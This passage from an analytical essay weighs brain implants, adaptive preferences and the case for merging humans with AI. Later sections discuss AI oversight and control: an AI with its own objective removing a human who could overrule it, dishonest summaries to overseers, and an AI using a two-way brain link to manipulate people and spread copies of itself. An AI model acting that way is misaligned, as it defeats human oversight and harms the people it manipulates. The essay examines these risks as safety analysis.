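Even if the devices were easy to remove and no rival country had them, people would still have to want to go back. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to explain adaptive preference, in which people adjust what they want to what they can get. Someone who has lived with a machine for years might similarly come to want the life it gives them and see no reason to go back.

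In an essay for IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, the sociologist Steve Fuller argues that this is the main existential risk from technology, ahead of annihilation by hostile machines. He says people come to want the world they think most likely, because this makes them feel secure. Whether a change counts as a success then depends largely on whether people, perhaps in the next generation, have acquired values that make it look good. He adds that those who didn't survive the change, or who formed their values before it, might disagree.

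The worry is stronger for a device that acts on the brain. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because it couldn't reach them, and it might have wanted them again if it had found a ladder. A stimulator could change what a person wants directly, and keep doing so even if their circumstances changed, which would be useful to a dictator. Vooijs and colleagues mention a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose stimulator did nothing for her illness but made her much happier, and who asked to keep it on. They also mention a woman with severe depression who refused to have her stimulator removed despite several suicide attempts linked to the treatment.

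Neither woman was necessarily wrong. Happiness is a good reason to keep a device, and a depressed patient may reasonably hold on to her last hope of treatment. But each woman's device may have influenced her judgment about whether to keep it. Researchers have done little to find out how often this happens. Vooijs and colleagues found no study that systematically assessed patients' psychological state before and after removal.

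People can approve of a change after it has happened without being under its influence. Hardly anyone who can read would want to lose the ability, and this is good evidence that reading is worthwhile, partly because people who can't read usually want to learn. Approval is most convincing when it comes from people who haven't undergone the change as well as those who have. Patient 6's case meets this standard fairly well. Before the implant, she hated her epilepsy and the harm it did her. Her reasons for liking the device, such as being able to take a bath safely, make sense to someone who has never had an implant. And because the implant only gave warnings, it couldn't have stimulated her brain into liking it.

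The teacher's use of the mood stimulator fails the test because, before she had it, she would have been appalled by the idea of spending her days on the sofa, and the device was built to produce the contentment she felt later.

Doctors can sometimes get a better answer by switching the stimulator off and asking again, as they did with the Dutch patient who had become manic. This doesn't work for someone who has had an implant since early childhood and can't remember life without it. A society where people grow up with implants could still listen to those who had never had one, and to people like Patient 3 in the epilepsy trial. Her device was "always beeping and always red". It made her feel that she had no control, and she became depressed. If everyone had an implant, and those who had disliked theirs were no longer heard from, universal approval would be much weaker evidence than it seemed.

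Zhao and Lin's proposal runs into this problem. They argue that a patient who agrees before surgery to give up an implant later can't know what living with it will be like. If she comes to depend on it or feel that it is part of her, they say, researchers should ask her again before removing it, and leaving a trial shouldn't automatically mean losing the implant. This would have helped Patient R. But if a stimulator changed what its wearer wanted, the rule would give the final say to the person the device had influenced most. One answer would be to follow the rule but ask her with the stimulation off, wherever that was safe.

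### The value of waiting

All five obstacles are easier to deal with before millions of people have a device. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that irreversibility can be a reason to wait, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Their example was a wild area, which people can still develop later if they wait, but can't restore if they develop it now and regret it.

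Suppose a country is considering an implant for everyone. There is a 50% chance that it will turn out well, which would be worth 100 points, and a 50% chance that it will turn out badly, which would cost 80. If the country goes ahead now and can't reverse the decision, the expected result is

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10

Now suppose that ten years of small trials would reveal which it was. The country could then adopt the implant only if it was good. Even if the delay reduced the benefit from 100 to 80, waiting would be worth

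0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40

So waiting is much better, though going ahead now also looks worthwhile on average. But if the country could undo a bad result after ten years, losing only 10 points in total, going ahead now would be worth 45 points and waiting would be slightly worse. The case for delay therefore depends on the change being hard to reverse and on learning something in the meantime. Ten years without learning anything would leave the country with the same gamble and less time to enjoy the benefits.

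In Salon, Goldstein appeals to the precautionary principle in the same spirit. Under the version he quotes, which comes from environmental policy, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. He thinks nanodevices urgently need a rule like this. The limit to cost-effective measures matters because precautions have drawbacks too.

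Some of those losses are irreversible too. If an implant would save 100,000 lives a year, a ten-year delay would lead to a million deaths. The calculation above includes those deaths in a 20-point loss that a country might make up later, but no later discovery could bring those people back. This objection is strongest for medical implants, because a healthy person who waits ten years for a better memory will usually still be alive to get it.

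Treatment and enhancement can't be kept entirely apart, since the same electrode array can treat paralysis or enhance a healthy person. But a country could offer the implant first to people who are too ill to wait, and learn from them before deciding about everyone else. The BrainGate trial worked more or less like this. Six of its 14 participants died of their underlying disease during the trial, so a safer implant ten years later would have come too late for them.

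## The view that joining with machines makes humans safer

Elon Musk and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil see refusing enhancement as the greater danger, because they expect machines outside the body to become far more capable than any unenhanced person. They therefore reject the assumption behind the case for waiting, which is that little will get worse in the meantime.

### The case for merging

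Kurzweil expects people to become "a combination of our natural intelligence and our cybernetic intelligence", as quoted in PC Gamer. Molecule-sized robots called nanobots would make the link by entering the brain through its smallest blood vessels. He thinks they will help expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. He has also responded to the worry about reversibility, saying in a discussion published as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) that the nanobots would need no surgery and could be "programmed and ordered to leave".

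Musk argues, in Erler and Müller's summary, that advancing AI will make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. In a 2017 talk in Dubai, he said merging was mostly a matter of bandwidth, the speed of the connection between the brain and the computer.

Warwick fears enhanced people, but he also fears what would happen without them. In an old article for Times Higher Education, he predicted that machines as intelligent as humans could reduce people to "a life of slavery". He thought nobody would be able to switch them off, just as nobody can switch off the internet. In *Homo Technologicus*, he writes that "standing still is not an option" and describes a danger in each choice. If humanity agreed to do without enhanced people, intelligent machines might take control of the Earth, but if it chose enhancement, society might not cope with such a sudden jump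 in evolution.

The argument is strongest if one accepts that capable AI is coming whatever anyone does, because no country trusts its rivals to stop. People who can't follow what the machines are doing would then approve decisions they didn't understand, and eventually they would no longer be asked. Enhancement would keep at least some humans able to understand and object. Even an implant with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would be worth having if it cut the chance of AI causing one from 10% to 5%.

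Warwick's dilemma leaves out a third choice: refusing the implants and restraining the machines. A worldwide agreement to restrain AI would be hard to reach, but performing brain surgery on billions of people would also be hard. Merging would also do little to protect anyone who stayed unenhanced, since Warwick expects enhanced people to treat them the way people treat cows. And if Schneider is right to doubt that chips can be conscious, merging might not save the people who merged either.

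Merging can help only if slow communication is what holds people back, a faster link brings control as well as information, and the technology arrives in time.

### How fast people and implants communicate

In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Cybernetics*, Warwick (2013) calls human communication "extremely poor, particularly in terms of speed, power and precision". One brain has to turn its complex signals into sound, and another has to turn the sound back into signals. He concludes that anyone who could skip this conversion would be considerably more intelligent and might leave "mere (unchipped) humans" behind.

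Engineers measure speed in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, by a rough estimate that goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon. Counting five characters to a word,

bits per second = words per minute × 5 / 60

The table shows the results of this formula for typical human speeds and for some of the best implants. The speeds of the speech implants come from bdnews24's *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026). The typing figure comes from The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type*, which describes a man with a spinal cord injury who tries to move his fingers as if on a keyboard.

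| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | about 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Very fast typing by hand | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Speech implant, faster system | 78 words a minute | 6.5 |
| Speech implant, nearly two years of use | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Typing implant | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |

These rates depend heavily on how the bits are counted. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues put speech at about 39 bits a second in 17 languages, because they allowed for less predictability. The typing implant offers 30 characters. If all were equally likely, each would carry log₂30 = 4.9 bits, and the rate would be 9 bits a second instead of 1.8. Cursor tests do treat every target as equally likely, and Neuralink used this method to get the 8.0 bits a second that *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) reports and the higher scores the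 company has announced since.

The same paper gives a speed of 50 to 100 bits a second for implants, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure for Neuralink. It gives 8 to 12 for a Meta wristband that reads muscle signals through the skin. If the wristband figure is right, a healthy person could have a link about as fast as the best implant without an operation.

These are early devices, and more electrodes will probably make them faster, but perhaps only as fast as the mouth and hands. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who found that typing, movement, perception and memory all run at roughly 10 bits a second. The figure counts only choices that affect the result. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes many precise finger movements, but chooses which face to turn only a few times a second. If people choose that slowly,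 a better implant would transmit their choices more reliably but wouldn't help them choose faster. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that an advanced Neuralink might one day let people communicate about as fast as they can by phone.

Jiang admits that these measurements came from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out that people think faster than their bodies can express. A designer who can picture a chair may need an hour to draw it, and an implant that could read the picture would save most of that hour. But she would still have to check that the implant had produced the chair she meant. Jiang expects this checking to become a limit as implants improve, because they will also pick up words that a person considers and rejects.

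Besides faster typing, Kurzweil and Warwick hope to move new knowledge and abilities into the brain. But Jiang argues that a skill such as playing the piano can't be copied like a file, because one pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice. He leaves open whether facts could be transferred. So the claim about the bottleneck is unproven, and the evidence so far is mostly against it.

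### Whether a faster link would bring control

Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 decisions a minute and its supervisor can review 30 of them, or 3%. An implant that doubled the supervisor's speed would let her review 6%. If the next version of the agent worked twice as fast, she would be back to 3%.

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav objects to most proposals for merging because a person at a keyboard can already correct an AI system, inspect it or rate its answers, and an implant would let her do the same things faster. The extra speed won't help much unless one of those things makes the system safe.

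Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simple model. Let Φ be the brain's capacity to process information, and F the information that has to pass between the brain and the attached machine. The brain can't handle more than its capacity, so F ≤ Φ. If the amount a person can genuinely consent to is g(Φ, F), and g rises with both, then

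g(Φ, F) ≤ g(Φ, Φ)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the machine, so the person's ability to consent stops growing however powerful the machine becomes. Kitamura assumes that AI outside the body, meanwhile, improves exponentially. As a remedy, he proposes adding living brain tissue grown from stem cells, but he admits this could threaten the person's identity.

The result follows almost directly from his assumption that only the brain can give consent. It doesn't show that control is impossible, because people often control things they can't follow in detail. The head of a hospital can approve a plan for a new ward without checking every pipe. But she relies on her engineers to tell her the truth. Someone overseeing an AI system would rely on its summaries in the same way, and a faster link wouldn't make those summaries more honest.

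Companies would also face pressure to leave the human out. As niplav points out, once the AI was better at most of the work, the person would slow the team down, and companies that used AI alone could outcompete it. An AI system with its own objective would have a further reason to get rid of a partner who could overrule it. Even Warwick (2016), in *Transhumanism*, asks whether it is acceptable for enhanced people to "become mere nodes on an intelligent machine network", an outcome far from what Musk's argument promises.

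### Whether the technology would arrive in time

METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a system can complete half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the longest its tests could reliably measure. The tests are mainly software work, and a correction in March cut some recent figures by up to 20%, but the rise is still very fast. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both estimated that task length doubles about every four months.

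Speech implants have become more accurate and easier to live with, but not obviously faster. In August 2023, two research teams reported speeds of 62 and 78 words a minute, the figures bdnews24 mentions. The home system that Card and colleagues reported in 2026 is slower than either. New trials start with one person at a time. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes a 68-year-old woman in Michigan who was the first participant in a speech trial by the company Paradromics. Her operation took four hours.

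If 300 people have brain-computer interfaces now and the number doubles every year, it will take about 15 years to reach ten million. A link ten times faster than today's would also keep its advantage for only about 13 months if the supervisor's task grew in step with METR's measure of AI task length, since a tenfold increase is a little more than three doublings at four months each. This is only a rough illustration, because longer tasks don't necessarily need proportionally more supervision.

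Kurzweil's own dates have the same problem, because people would have to live alongside very capable AI for years before they could merge with it. In 2024 he told Science Friday that he still expected AI to pass the Turing test (passing for human in conversation) in 2029, and that Musk expected it within two years. But he also says that "nanobots will connect our brains to the cloud" in the 2030s, according to NAB Amplify.

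Kurzweil could reply that AI will help to invent the nanobots, and it may well speed up the research. But that AI would exist before the nanobots did, so people without implants would have to keep control of it. If they could, merging would be less urgent than he and Musk suggest.

### Proposals to use interfaces for AI safety

Some researchers have more modest hopes. In *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Burns looked at whether interfaces could, within about five years, help people oversee advanced AI in real time and step in faster. Niplav collects other proposals, mostly for enhancing safety researchers, joining people to AI systems, or using brains as a source of information about human values.

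The simplest proposal is to make researchers smarter with implants, which might help them solve AI safety problems sooner. But researchers who make AI more powerful could use the same implants, so both kinds of research might speed up equally. Enhancement would improve safety only if safety researchers got the implants first, or if the implants made people wiser as well as smarter.

In one version of merging, a person would do the part of the work most likely to go wrong. For example, an enhanced human might make the long-term plans while the AI handled short tasks. In another version, the person would monitor the AI's reasoning in real time for signs of deception. In both versions the human would be slower than the AI, so a company racing its competitors would be tempted to remove the human.

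The third proposal would use brain readings to tell AI systems what people want. A system would show someone several possible outcomes, an interface would record how desirable she found each one, and the system would aim for the one she found most desirable. This might capture reactions that people find hard to put into words. But niplav doubts that the brain stores a person's final aims separately from her habits and passing wishes. The teacher's brain might register great contentment while she is on the sofa, and a system that learned from it would make the same mistake as her stimulator.

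Better brain data could also make AI harder to control. McCay (2026) describes the hypothesis that AI developers will use neurotechnology to find out how brains learn from so little data and energy. If this made AI systems cheaper to build, more companies and countries could build powerful ones, and regulators would have more systems to watch. McCay and his colleagues leave open whether this will happen, and note that brain-inspired AI might instead be safer.

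Niplav's most serious objection is that a fast link between a brain and a computer can carry signals in both directions. An AI system that could send signals into someone's brain might take control of that person and use them to run more copies of itself on other computers. Designers could let the link send only a few signals to one small area of the brain, but that would make it less useful and might not be enough. People have long experience of resisting spoken lies, but nothing has prepared the brain to resist direct manipulation of its cells. Nobody has shown that an AI system could take control of a person this way, and present brain stimulators are far too crude to do it.

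A link that only read the brain would avoid this danger, though an AI system could still learn a lot about the person's psychology and try to manipulate her through a screen. Recording her preferences and passing on her commands require only this kind of link. Overall, niplav came to value research on interfaces somewhat more for safety, perhaps by a factor of 1.5, but still expected other approaches to do more good.

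### What putting the software inside the body adds

The merging argument also poses a problem for the original argument about implants. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 weren't running in implants. If autonomous software can already endanger people from a data centre, it isn't obvious why putting it in the body would make it more dangerous.

The clearest reason is direct access to the brain. A chatbot would have to persuade the teacher to accept a bad outcome, while a brain stimulator could make her content with it.

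The difficulty of removing an implant adds less risk than it seems to, because doctors can usually switch the implant off. Removing AI from a country's banks and power stations might be much harder than removing it from one person's head, as Warwick's remark about the internet suggests. People can also come to depend on AI without an implant. The Polish doctors who seemed to lose some of their skill at finding growths had only used AI on a screen. Still, an implant can put someone in intensive care if it stops stimulating her brain, which an ordinary computer program can't do.

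Medical oversight reduces the risk more than implants' limited power does, because limited power helps only if the AI system has to run inside the implant. A company can send a new AI agent to millions of phones in a day, while a brain implant has to go through trials with a handful of volunteers. Warwick writes that in Britain an experiment like his needs approval from the authority that runs the hospital and from a research ethics committee, and that the medical devices regulator has to approve any implant meant for many people. He adds that no organization has to approve it on behalf of society as a whole. These checks protect patients fairly well, but they were not designed to assess what would happen if half the population had the device.

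Implants probably make little difference to the risk of extinction. An AI system capable of killing everyone would be unlikely to need them, and at present it could reach far more people through their phones. Implants matter more for the risk of a lasting loss of control, because people can take control back only if enough of them still want to. If 5% of people had implants that an AI system could influence, the other 95% could still object. But the 5% might include the people who oversee AI, since some of the safety proposals would give them implants first. Everyone else would be relying on the overseers' judgment, so the overseers' implants should be able to read the brain but not stimulate it.
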